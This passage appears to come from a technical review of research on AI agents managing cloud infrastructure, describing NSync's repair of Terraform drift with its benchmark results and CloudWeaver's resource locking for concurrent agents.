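1. NSync takes the cloud provider's log of API calls, which includes changes from every interface, and discards calls that only read.
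2. A model labels each remaining call, for example as a creation or an update. Ordinary code then cancels out temporary changes, such as a machine that somebody created and later deleted.
3. An agent edits the Terraform files. One tool, `drift_report`, lists the resources that still differ, and another makes the agent review its own edits.
4. After a success, the agent can save notes about the project for the next repair.

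To test it, the researchers created 372 cases of drift in five Terraform projects, each with between 47 and 1,930 resources. They deployed each project to AWS and changed it from a separate workspace, so the original state file had no record of the change. A repair counted as correct if Terraform then had nothing left to do except import new resources into its state. All the agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

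| Agent | Correct at the first attempt | Correct in at least one of three attempts | Tokens per repair |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| General agent with file and shell tools | 49% | 71% | 690,000 |
| NSync without saved notes | 76% | 95% | 400,000 |
| NSync | 80% | 97% | 470,000 |

The general agent often made mistakes because of Terraform's plan. Terraform treats the description as correct when it creates a plan, so after the engineer's repair, the plan would change the timeout from 60 back to 30. The agent sometimes concluded that applying this plan would fix the drift, but doing so would have undone the repair. `drift_report` presents the same difference as something missing from the description. Without that tool, NSync's score over three attempts fell from 98% to 60% on one of the five projects.

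The first-attempt score is the better guide to unattended use, because an operator given three different repairs has to work out which one is correct. At a first-attempt score of 80%, ten repairs have about an 11% chance of all being correct if failures are independent. Newer models would probably do better. A more basic limit is that NSync keeps every outside change. If an attacker had added a host to the permitted list, NSync would write that host into the desired state, and Terraform would then add it back if someone removed it by hand. A reviewer still has to decide which drift to keep and which to reverse.

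### Coordinating writers beneath the tools

NSync repairs drift after it has happened. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is a more fundamental weakness, because an IaC tool can order the changes within its own workflow but has no information about changes from any other. Splitting the infrastructure into separate state files doesn't solve this, since two workflows can still depend on the same network or use up the same quota.

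In one example, agent A wants to delete a virtual machine permanently, and agent B wants to replace it by deleting and recreating it. If B deletes the machine first, A's request fails because there is nothing to delete. B then creates the replacement, and A's retry deletes it. If A goes first, B finds the machine already gone and creates a new one, which defeats A's purpose. Neither agent can learn from the error message that the other exists.

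Li and colleagues are building CloudWeaver, a layer between all these tools and the cloud provider. It intercepts each API call, works out which resources the call affects and locks them before passing it on. The locks follow the structure of the cloud, so creating a machine in a subnet blocks the deletion of that subnet but not the creation of another machine there. For limits such as quotas, CloudWeaver reserves the amount each call needs, so that two agents can't both claim the last free address. When it refuses or delays a call, it reports what the conflicting agent is trying to do. A would learn that B is replacing the machine, and could stop retrying and ask its operator.

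The evidence so far is one small test on Azure, with six operations from three sessions. Two of the operations added different subnets to the same network, and Azure doesn't allow those additions to run at the same time.

| Method | Time | Operations completed |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| One operation at a time | 33.03 s | 6 of 6 |
| Everything that seemed independent at once | 18.33 s | 5 of 6 |
| CloudWeaver | 25.55 s | 6 of 6 |

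The test used a fixed sequence of calls, so it doesn't show how agents would respond to the conflict reports. Someone also has to write rules for each cloud provider describing which operations interfere, and a conflict would go undetected if its rule were missing. CloudWeaver would stop two agents from changing the same machine at once, but it wouldn't check whether the machine should exist.
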